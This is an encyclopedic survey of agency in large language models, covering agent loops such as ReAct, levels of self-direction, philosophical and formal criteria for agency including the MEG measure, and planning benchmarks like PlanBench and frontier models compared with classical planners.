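# Agency in large language models: planning, self-guidance and the choice of problems

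## What it means for a language model to act as an agent

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again. Agency is the capacity to act toward goals, and its degree depends partly on which goals and methods the system chooses for itself. Since 2023, researchers have tested how far language models can direct themselves, from keeping to a plan to finding a problem worth working on.

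The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare definitions from two companies. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires the model to direct its own processes and tool use. A program that follows a fixed sequence of steps without supervision would meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Lassiter and Bent prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree, and they group tests of agents under five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency of memory, context and intent over time). The philosophical question of what makes something an agent is older, and its requirements are stricter.

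### From text predictor to reasoning model

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the network until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in Wikipedia articles, news stories and other documents. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert told the newsletter Understanding AI that the model at this point is mostly an autocomplete model. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because many documents contain one question after another.

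Instruction training turns a language model into one that answers. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes the common method. Human raters pick the better of two responses, the developer trains another model to predict their choices, and that model's scores become the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. This rewards replies that people like, but it provides little information about how well the model handles the twentieth step of a long task.

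Imitation breaks down on long tasks. Around 2009 Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, recorded himself playing a kart-racing game and trained a network to copy his button presses. The network drove well for a few seconds and then drifted off the track. Ross was a good driver, so his recordings held few examples of how to get back from the edge. Each small error put the network in a situation it had seen less often, which made the next error more likely. Ross and his adviser Drew Bagnell described these compounding errors in a 2011 paper. Even if errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes twenty steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time, and it does worse when one error leads to another. Ross fixed the problem by letting the network drive while he supplied the correct steering, so that it learned to recover.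 Language models can go wrong in too many ways for people to correct them all by hand.

Reasoning training automates the correction by using problems whose answers software can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out a long chain of thought, and training reinforces the attempts that end in a correct answer. OpenAI's o1 began the trend in September 2024, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports that nearly every other major laboratory followed. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a paper showing that responses grew longer as training went on. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), says that models trained this way learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth over it. The method works only on a model that already succeeds some of the time, since otherwise there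 is nothing to reinforce. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* gives this requirement as one reason the method became practical only with models from about 2024.

### The loop of thought, action and observation

A reasoning model on its own only writes text. It can act when it runs in a loop, and *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave that loop a form that many later systems resemble. At step t the agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the full record of its observations (o) and actions (a). It picks its next action according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives each possible action a probability based on that record. *ReAct* enlarges the set of possible actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation. It only adds to the context, so that later choices can draw on it.

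In one of their tasks, the agent must find out whom the cartoonist Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after. It has only three tools: "search" returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, "lookup" returns the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, and "finish" submits an answer.

1. The opening thought strips the question down to what matters, which is the origin of Milhouse's name. The action is a search for "Milhouse". The observation is a short description of the character that names his voice actor and his creator, with nothing about the name.
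2. The next thought records that the paragraph lacks the answer and proposes looking for the phrase "named after". The action is that lookup. The observation is a sentence saying that Milhouse was named after US president Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous.
3. The last thought draws the conclusion, and the action is to finish with "Richard Nixon".

The researchers wrote this run by hand as one of six worked examples in the prompt for such questions. PaLM-540B, a Google model, then had to follow the same pattern on new questions. On HotpotQA, the question set this example comes from, the full loop got 27.4% right, compared with 25.7% for actions without thoughts and 29.4% for thoughts without actions. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, the loop scored 60.9%, higher than both. Among the failures that Yao and colleagues examined, invented facts accounted for 56%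 when the model only reasoned and none when it could also search. However, 47% of the loop's failures were reasoning errors, including a characteristic one in which the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

The scaffold is the software that runs the model in a loop and supplies its tools, memory and standing prompt. Its code can be short. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models that use tools in a loop and respond to feedback from their environment, often with a stopping condition such as a maximum number of turns.

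Memory is a difficulty for agents because the context has to fit into the model's context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once. The Milhouse question fits easily, but a programming job of several hundred actions, each returning pages of output, may not. The model's weights do not ordinarily change during a run, so whatever falls out of the window is lost unless the scaffold has kept it. Scaffolds therefore summarise old turns, or give the model a tool for writing notes to a file and reading them back later. An agent that resumes work from its notes depends on what it recorded several hours earlier, which is one limit on its time horizon, the length of task it can complete.

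### Four levels of self-direction

To judge how much an agent directs itself, we have to ask what the person handed over and what the agent chose. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the example of a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. This request can be used to illustrate four levels of self-direction.

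1. Carrying out a specified step. The person picks a report and asks for a summary of it.
2. Choosing the method for a given goal. The person asks what share of American firms use generative AI, and the agent picks the search terms, the sources and the calculation. The Milhouse run belongs here.
3. Choosing subgoals. The person makes the broad request and the agent divides it up: survey the literature, frame narrower questions, find data for them, drop a question when the data turn out to be missing.
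4. Choosing which problem to work on. Nobody has mentioned generative AI. The agent has a general instruction to do useful economics, or no instruction at all, and settles on this question over others.

The distinction between choosing a method and choosing subgoals is blurry, because a long enough method contains subgoals. Feng and colleagues raise a similar question, about where short-term planning ends and long-term planning begins, and leave it open. The other distinctions are easier to make in practice. Anthropic separates agents from workflows, in which prewritten code fixes the path and calls the model at set points. Most workflows limit the model to specified steps, but in one pattern a central model divides up the task and assigns the parts to other models, so it chooses subgoals within a structure that a programmer built.

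These levels differ from the better-known scales of autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces those scales back through the levels used for self-driving cars to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues follow this tradition with five levels named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their scale measures how far the designers intend an agent to run without the user's involvement, which they treat as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. One of their examples shows that the amount of supervision doesn't determine how much an agent chooses for itself. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day in the background unsupervised, which gives it high autonomy on their scale even though every step it takes is specified. An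 agent could also pick its own research problem and still have to ask permission before each experiment.

Judging whether a result matters, which researchers often call research taste, is a separate ability from those in the four levels. A model can use it to rank other people's research proposals without directing any work itself, while an agent that is free to choose its own problems may lack it and so choose badly. There is some reason to expect this ability to lag behind the others, because reasoning training relies on answers that software can check. A program can confirm that a proof is valid, but no comparable program can check whether the theorem was worth proving. Broad ratings of agents can hide this gap. For instance, Lassiter and Bent's dimension of goal-directed behaviour combines forming, understanding and achieving objectives, so a system could do well on it by achieving objectives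 that people set.

### Prompt, scaffold and model

Suppose an agent is asked to fix one fault in a program and also repairs three others that nobody mentioned. This apparent initiative may come from an instruction in the system prompt to leave the code in good order, from a scaffold that sends an instruction to continue whenever the agent reports that it has finished, or from training that rewarded thoroughness. The transcript alone is often not enough to determine which.

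Experiments show that each of the three can change the behaviour considerably. For the prompt, the evidence comes from a dispute over ReAct. Yao and colleagues credited their results to interleaving thought and action, and reported that performance was robust to the choice of examples. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found instead that performance depended on close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, and that neither the interleaving nor the content of the thoughts explained it. Even replacing words with synonyms disrupted the results. If that is right, much of the apparent planning in tasks such as ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, came from the people who wrote the examples.

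The scaffold's contribution to an agent's performance is easy to overlook because it looks like routine engineering. When Anthropic's engineers built an agent for SWE-bench, a test of real software faults, they spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. The model kept making mistakes with file locations after it had moved to another folder. The engineers changed the tool to require the full path, and the mistakes stopped. Someone who saw only the agent's behavior before and after the change might have attributed the improvement to the model rather than the tool.

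Yao and colleagues ran the same ALFWorld prompts on two models. PaLM-540B succeeded in 70.9% of the games and OpenAI's GPT-3 in 78.4%, even though the researchers had selected the prompts for their results with PaLM. They suggest instruction training as a possible cause of GPT-3's higher score. Training can also teach a model a habit that would otherwise have to come from the prompt. With two smaller versions of PaLM, the researchers' method, ReAct, was the worst of four when they used prompting alone, but the best after further training on 3,000 successful runs. A behaviour that comes entirely from the prompt in one model may therefore be built into another, so a finding about where it comes from holds only for the model tested.

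An agent's performance depends on its model, prompt and scaffold. Varying the model while keeping the other two fixed gives a fair comparison, but only for that prompt and scaffold, because the parts interact. For example, tools tuned to one model's mistakes may not help another. Many studies test a single combination, so their results describe that combination rather than the model alone.

### From AutoGPT to the models of late 2026

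OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and programs that made it prompt itself appeared within weeks. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, published Auto-GPT (now usually written AutoGPT) on 30 March, according to *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023). Auto-GPT could search the internet and kept its memory in a vector database, which returns passages close in meaning to a query. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, was trying to automate the founding of a company when he built a simpler program, BabyAGI. His original version did not execute its responses, but other developers soon added that ability.

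Both programs worked similarly. The user gave a goal, such as a week's meal plan, and the software prompted GPT-4 to write a to-do list and then work through the items one at a time. GPT-4 nominally chose its own subgoals, though the software required it to have them. The lists were mostly reasonable, but GPT-4 carried out the tasks poorly. Understanding AI cites an early reviewer whose BabyAGI kept rewriting its first task and never moved on to the second, and attributes such failures to compounding errors of the kind Ross had seen on the race track. Tom's Hardware tried both programs that spring and could not find one practical task they did well. By the end of 2023, most people had stopped using them.

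Better models revived the idea. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an upgraded version in October. According to one trade report, a larger unreleased model judged its outputs during training. StackBlitz had tried early in 2024 to build a tool for making whole applications from a single prompt, but found the models too inaccurate. It tested the new generation in the middle of the year and built the product. Reasoning models followed, starting with o1. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, identifies another turning point in November 2025, above all for programming. The leading models of late 2026 include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both released that September. Many of the best-known experiments on agency used GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which predate the spread of reasoning training.

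## Philosophical and formal criteria for agency

Philosophers disagree about what makes a system an agent. Some ask only whether goals explain its behaviour. Others look at how the system learned that behaviour, or at whether anything can go well or badly for it. The answers often differ between a chat model, which replies to a message and stops, and the same model running in a loop.

### Predicting behaviour from goals

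The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed one of the most permissive criteria, the intentional stance. An observer who takes this stance assumes that a system has beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and goals would do. If the predictions are good, Dennett counts the system as a believer in the full sense. According to *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), he excludes thermometers by also requiring that beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

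The main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 with GPT-3.5. Each resident has a written backstory, and software around the model records the resident's experiences as sentences in a memory file. The model rates these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise. One resident's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That resident invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like and worked the answers into the plan. An observer who ignored the goal would see only a long list of seemingly unrelated conversations.

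Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories of belief and desire allow agents like those in Smallville to have both. Even the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory seems to allow it. His theory requires internal states that cause behaviour and have meanings we can evaluate (as true or false, for instance), and the ordinary generalisations about beliefs and desires must be largely true of these states. A Smallville resident's states are English sentences in a file, and they shape its plans. The theories that may exclude such agents either tie desire to conscious experience or define mental states by the details of human psychology.

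This argument depends heavily on the scaffold, which supplies the memory file and the daily planning routine. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider the chat model without the scaffold. They ask whether the model represents the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence of representation. For example, researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and could then read from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%.

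Goldstein and Levinstein reach no firm conclusion about action. Some favourable evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An early ChatGPT model tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. However, small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute any single goal to it. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to their case, and they suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, one with the goal of winning at chess and another with the goal of writing a poem. Alternatively, a stable goal such as pleasing the user might underlie all the variation.

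The claim that a model aims to please the user is hard to test, because almost any helpful answer fits it. If each conversation is a separate agent, however, its goal should at least survive rewording and interruption within that conversation. An agent that works for hours offers many more chances to check this than a chat of three messages.

### Playing a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers another explanation for the variation between conversations, one that attributes less agency to the model. It describes a chat model as playing whatever character the prompt and the conversation set up. The character may have ambitions, but the underlying model, which the paper calls the simulator, has no goals of its own, not even simulated ones. In the paper's account, a dialogue agent acts, but it "doesn't act *for itself*".

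Shanahan and colleagues think a chat model keeps a range of characters open and narrows it as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person answering the questions picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a chat model only produces answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well.

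The example applies to a model whose only memory is the visible conversation. Shanahan and colleagues note that an agent could easily avoid the problem by writing the object down in a hidden monologue. Chains of thought and saved notes now allow this, so an agent in a loop can commit to an object or a plan. Shanahan and colleagues also concentrate on base models, which have had only pre-training, and say that the effect of reinforcement learning on their argument is unclear. The role-play view is therefore less secure for the heavily trained models of late 2026, but it remains a good explanation of how a goal can appear when the prompt sets up a character who would have that goal.

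Describing an agent's behavior as role-play also offers little reassurance about what it will do. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once an agent can send email or reach a bank account, the distinction between acting for itself and playing the part of an agent that does so starts to look "a little moot".

### Learning from consequences

Two systems that behave alike may have learned to do so in different ways, and Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this difference matters for agency. On this account, reinforcement learning produces agents, while supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the right output for each input, does not. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to inputs, which is enough to satisfy criteria that Butlin takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is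 useful for, and it produces systems that Butlin describes as exploiting the effects of their outputs on later inputs to do well over a whole episode. For example, a chess program trained this way can learn to give up a piece now for a better position later. A program that labels photographs can't learn to make such trade-offs, because its label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

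Butlin's criterion fits some stages of language model training better than others. In pre-training, the document already exists, so the model's guess has no effect on what comes next. Training on human preferences rewards a whole reply, so earlier words can matter for later ones, but the episode usually ends before anyone responds. Reasoning training makes the episode much longer, and checking a calculation may bring a reward only thousands of tokens later. Reinforcement learning with tools fits the criterion best, because a command can change the files that the model reads next.

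On this account, acting in a loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. In the ReAct experiments, PaLM-540B acted in a loop without reinforcement learning, so it would not count as an agent even when it answered correctly. A chat model with long reasoning training might count as one. Systems that search ahead using a model of their environment may have a stronger form of agency, acting for reasons, so evidence of planning inside the network is also relevant.

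### Self-maintenance and norms of one's own

The strictest of these criteria come from the enactive tradition, which explains minds by starting from living bodies and their activity. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies three conditions that Barandiaran and others set out in 2009.

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its environment.
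- Normativity: its continued existence depends on what it does, so some things are good or bad for it.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its actions, because it regulates its exchange with the environment according to those norms.

A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three criteria. Its metabolism builds its membrane and its other parts, sugar is good for it because it needs sugar to survive, and it changes its movement to get more. A hospital patient under a nurse's care also has norms, but when the nurse moves the patient, the movement is not the patient's action.

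According to Barandiaran and Almendros, ChatGPT fails each condition for agency. People maintain it, an external error measure shapes it during training, and it does nothing until it receives a prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to leave himself notes. Running the model in a loop helps with asymmetry, since its own output becomes part of what it responds to next, but they think the system still lacks individuality and norms of its own.

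They offer as evidence that a language model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look, but this is out of date because reasoning models often go back and correct themselves without being asked. Their main argument doesn't depend on performance, so a better model would not refute it, though a different kind of system might. They allow that the self-sustaining organisation could be a network of habits instead of a metabolism, which leaves open whether an artificial system could ever develop one.

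### Whose goals?

A recurring objection is that a language model's goals belong to someone else. The user writes the instruction, the developer chooses the reward, and the training text supplies the patterns of purposeful speech. Barandiaran and Almendros say that the model's purposes come from that text, much as a road sign gets its meaning from the people who use it.

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) judge whether a system is an agent by what is up to the system itself. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but it isn't up to a Mars rover whether to explore. A self-driving laboratory can generate hypotheses, test them and use the results to form new ones without human feedback, but they call it merely self-driven because people prescribe what it does and how. An agent's behaviour must also be authentic, meaning that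 it reflects what that particular system has experienced and learned. They conclude that current language models are not agents, though they think a Smallville-style memory combined with modules for scientific work might lead to one.

A goal that comes from outside can still be an agent's own. An employee who accepts an assignment acts on a goal that began with someone else, and people don't choose the upbringing or evolutionary history behind many of their desires. If a desire is a disposition to bring something about, its origin doesn't affect whether an agent has it. On this theory, the Smallville resident had a desire for the party even though the designers wrote it into the resident's backstory.

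The comparison with an employee has limits, because an employee has other goals to weigh the assignment against and can refuse it or resign. If deleting one sentence from a prompt removes every trace of a goal, the goal depended entirely on that sentence. Experimenters can test for this by removing the instruction or adding a conflicting one. A goal that comes from training should survive many changes of prompt. Experimenters can also give copies of the same model different histories, and a goal that comes from experience should then differ between the copies.

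A system can be an agent, and can choose its own methods and subgoals, even when its goals come from outside. But pursuing an assigned goal is much weaker evidence that the system can choose which problem to work on, because someone else made that choice.

If the origin of a system's goals matters by degree, a single threshold for agency may be unsuitable. The philosophers Symons and Abumusab, whom van Lier and Muñoz-Gil criticise, prefer to study agency in terms of dimensions and degrees. A profile of a system along these dimensions could show that putting a chat model in a loop increases its planning and its effect on the world but doesn't change the source of its goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that people need a threshold to decide whether to rely on a system as a machine or give it responsibilities as an agent. Profiles are more useful for comparing experiments, since most experiments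 change one ability at a time.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

A utility function U represents the goal by giving each outcome a value. As before, the policy π gives the probabilities of the system's actions. Real agents make mistakes, so the calculation doesn't assume perfect pursuit of U. For every average level of success that is possible, it takes the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. Together these policies form the set Π_U, and the score comes from the one that best predicts the system:

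MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here D is a decision, Pa_D is the set of variables that directly influence it, and |dom(D)| is the number of available actions. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the action taken, and the second measures how well a random guess predicts it. The formula sums the difference between the two over all decisions and averages it (E_π) over what the system actually does. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

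MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Getting the cheese has utility +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 90% of the time.

1. The policies in Π_U give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β sets how strongly the goal guides the choice. The best prediction has β = ln 3, which gives the move toward the cheese a probability of 0.9.
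2. The average log-probability of that prediction is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325.
3. A random guess between two actions has a log-probability of ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693.
4. The score is −0.325 − (−0.693) ≈ 0.37 nats.

A mouse that chooses by coin flip scores 0, one that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.37, the same as one that goes toward it 90% of the time, because the goal is equally useful for predicting either mouse's behaviour. The maximum grows with the number of decisions and options, so raw scores from long and short tasks are not comparable.

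MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal square and avoid a cliff. The score fell toward zero as they made the agent's actions more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal region, even though the agent still acted optimally, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes are chosen. If the outcome is the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, so we would learn little by scoring a language model on the text it writes. A researcher has to pick an effect of the text, such as whether a program passes its tests. Agents that run in a loop produce many more such effects than chat models, which affect little beyond their reader.

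A measure of goal-directedness also needs to account for instructions. Suppose a mouse always follows orders, half of which are to fetch the cheese and half to avoid it. It scores 0 if the outcome is only whether it gets the cheese, but 0.69 if the outcome also includes the order. Similarly, a model that faithfully pursues its users' goals could look aimless if the measure leaves out their instructions.

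MEG doesn't measure where a goal came from or whether the system experiences anything. It also doesn't separate final goals from means, since an agent can score at least as high for an intermediate step as for the result it leads to. A low score may reflect poor ability or a lack of effort. To try to tell these apart, researchers in some experiments on long tasks compare what a model does for a goal with what it is able to do. The score describes behaviour only in the conditions tested. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two nearly identical policies can receive very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations.

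*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes conceptual and technical problems with this definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It also criticises attempts to find goals inside a model. MacDermott and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They describe MEG as the evidence for goals in a chosen set of variables, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. An observer has to choose the variables, but once that choice is public, anyone can check whether the goal predicts the behaviour, so the score is less subjective than the paper's title suggests.

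### What would count as evidence

A single experiment rarely bears on all of these criteria. For example, success at a long programming task is relevant to the intentional stance but not to self-maintenance. Observing an agent that has no assigned task can reveal more about where its goals come from, although play needs separate criteria.

| Criterion | Evidence for agency | Evidence against agency |
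|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | The goal predicts what the system does in new situations and after a change of wording | The wording of the prompt predicts behaviour better than the goal does |
| Beliefs and desires as internal states | Editing a stored goal or belief changes the plan to match | Behaviour stays the same whatever the stored goal or belief |
| Role-play | The same goal persists when the prompt sets up a different character | The goal changes with the character |
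| Learning from consequences | Reinforcement learning taught the system to choose actions for their later effects | The behaviour comes from imitation or from examples in the prompt |
| Self-maintenance | The system sustains its own organisation and acts on norms that arise from it | People maintain the system and set its standards, however well it performs |
| Authenticity | Copies of one model develop different goals because of their different experiences | The prompt and the training account for the goals without reference to experience |
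| MEG | A goal predicts choices better than chance, with outcomes fixed in advance | The score stays near zero for every plausible outcome, which is only weak evidence |

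## Planning in puzzles and inside the network

Planning means working out a sequence of steps toward a goal before or while taking them. Researchers mainly test for it in language models by giving the model a puzzle with exact rules and having a program check the answer, or by looking inside the network for signs that it has chosen a later word before writing the earlier ones. The puzzle tests came first, and for several years their results supported the view that language models cannot plan at all.

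### A plan that a program can check

The simplest problems in this field are classical planning problems, in which the starting situation is fully known, every action has a predictable outcome, and a single agent takes one action at a time. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) write such a problem as ⟨D, I, G⟩. The domain D lists the available actions and the facts that can be true or false, I is the initial state, and G is the set of facts that must be true at the end.

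A state s is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), facts it makes true, add(a), and facts it makes false, del(a). The agent can take the action only if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the new state is then

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

A plan is a list of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state contains everything in G. A program can check this by updating the state one action at a time.

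In Blocksworld, the best-known domain, a hand moves blocks between stacks on a table. It holds one block at a time and can only take a block with nothing on top of it. One PlanBench problem starts with a red block on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one.

1. Unstack yellow from orange. Yellow is clear and the hand is empty, so the action is possible. The hand now holds yellow, and orange is clear.
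2. Put yellow down on the table. The hand is empty again.
3. Pick up orange. This is possible only because step 1 cleared it.
4. Stack orange on red. The preconditions are that the hand holds orange and that red is clear. The action makes "orange is on red" true, which is the goal, and makes "red is clear" false.

GPT-4 solved this problem in six actions. Before picking up the orange block, it also moved the red block off the blue one and onto the table. This was unnecessary, but the plan was valid and counted as correct. A plan that began with step 3 would have failed immediately, because the orange block would still have been covered.

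### PlanBench and the disguised names

Many early claims that language models could plan were based on everyday tasks, for which a model may remember a suitable plan from its training text. Valmeekam and his colleagues at Arizona State University built PlanBench to separate remembering from planning. Its main set contains 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 actions to solve. The researchers also made a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, by replacing the names of the actions, facts and objects with misleading words. The underlying problems are the same, and a conventional planning program solves both versions equally well.

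*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) compared earlier models with o1-preview, the first version of OpenAI's o1 that outsiders could use. The table shows how many of 600 problems each model solved.

| Version | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names, no worked example | 210 | 329 | 587 |
| Ordinary names, one worked example | 206 | 346 | no result |
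| Disguised names, no worked example | 1 | 0 | 317 |
| Disguised names, one worked example | 26 | 19 | 247 |

GPT-4's score fell from 35% to almost zero between the two versions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 55% to zero. A system that worked only from the rules in the prompt would have scored about the same on both. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that such models work by approximate retrieval, producing answers that resemble text in their training data.

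A milder explanation is that familiar names help a model keep track of the state and misleading ones get in the way. The researchers tested this by giving GPT-4 a key that translated the disguised names back into ordinary ones. Language models are good at translation, but GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems, so trouble with the vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation. Another PlanBench test shows how much copying can raise a score. An older model, InstructGPT-3, solved only 6.8% of new problems, but 77.8% when the prompt already contained the same problem and its solution, with only the order of the goals changed.

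Retrieval alone does not easily explain how o1-preview solved the 317 disguised problems. Those problems might have leaked into its training data, so the researchers made a new version with random strings for names, and o1-preview still solved 224 problems. They also switched the prompt from English to a formal planning language, so the new names may not account for all of the further drop.

Longer problems were much harder for o1-preview. It solved only 23.6% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 actions, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28. The researchers also made 100 of the small problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. The model identified only 27 of them as impossible, gave an empty plan for 19 and wrote out a full plan for the other 54. It cost about $42 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. The planning program Fast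 Downward solved all 600 standard problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A public argument in June 2025 also concerned length and impossible problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase gradually, including Blocksworld, the Tower of Hanoi and a river-crossing puzzle. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had room for longer ones. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent the collapse.

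Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with two main objections. First, the Tower of Hanoi test required the model to write out every move, and a puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. A model could know the method and still run out of output space or stop early. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program to print the moves, models could write one. Second, some of the river-crossing puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, yet the test counted these cases as failures.

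The second objection is correct about those puzzles, and a fair test would have given models credit for saying that they were impossible, as PlanBench did. But neither objection explains all the results. One model in the Apple study could reliably solve a Tower of Hanoi that took 31 moves but failed at a river crossing that took 11, even though the crossing was solvable and short enough to write out. This is likely because the Tower of Hanoi is far more common in training text. Lawsen's request for a program also tests a different ability, since a model can recall a famous algorithm without being able to carry it out step by step. The dispute therefore left open whether reasoning models could write out long plans for problems that were new to them.

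### Frontier models against planning programs

A later study found that they could. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they added in a later version of the paper. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, an elevator, planetary rovers and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a program called VAL checked every plan. The planning programs had 30 minutes per problem. The table gives the number solved out of 360.

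| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one that GPT-5 wrote for the elevator problem had 1,729. That is more than a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi requires, so length alone no longer prevents the strongest models from producing a valid plan.

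Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu comes from two domains. In Childsnack, which is about making and serving sandwiches, it solved 44 problems to the program's 23, and in Spanner, which is about collecting tools and tightening nuts, it solved 45 to the program's 30. Corrêa and colleagues note that models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. In the other six domains together, Gemini solved 156 problems and Scorpion Maidu 181. Gemini fell furthest behind in the rovers domain, where it solved 16 to the program's 31.

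When the names in the puzzles were replaced with random ones, GPT-5's score fell by about a quarter but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by only 6%. Some recall is still possible, because a model can recognise a familiar puzzle from its structure. Gemini often identified Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains in its chain of thought, but it never identified the remaining four. Its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recognising the puzzle therefore doesn't seem to explain its success with random names.

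The chains of thought also show that in Blocksworld, Gemini often moves every block to the table and then builds the target stacks from the bottom up, much as GPT-4 did in its six-step answer. This method works for any number of blocks and needs little search. Following it over hundreds of steps requires a model to keep accurate track of a changing state, which GPT-4 could not reliably do, but doesn't require it to compare many possible futures. Sokoban is a better test of whether a model can compare futures, because a box pushed into a corner can't be recovered. Gemini solved 15 of 45 Sokoban problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

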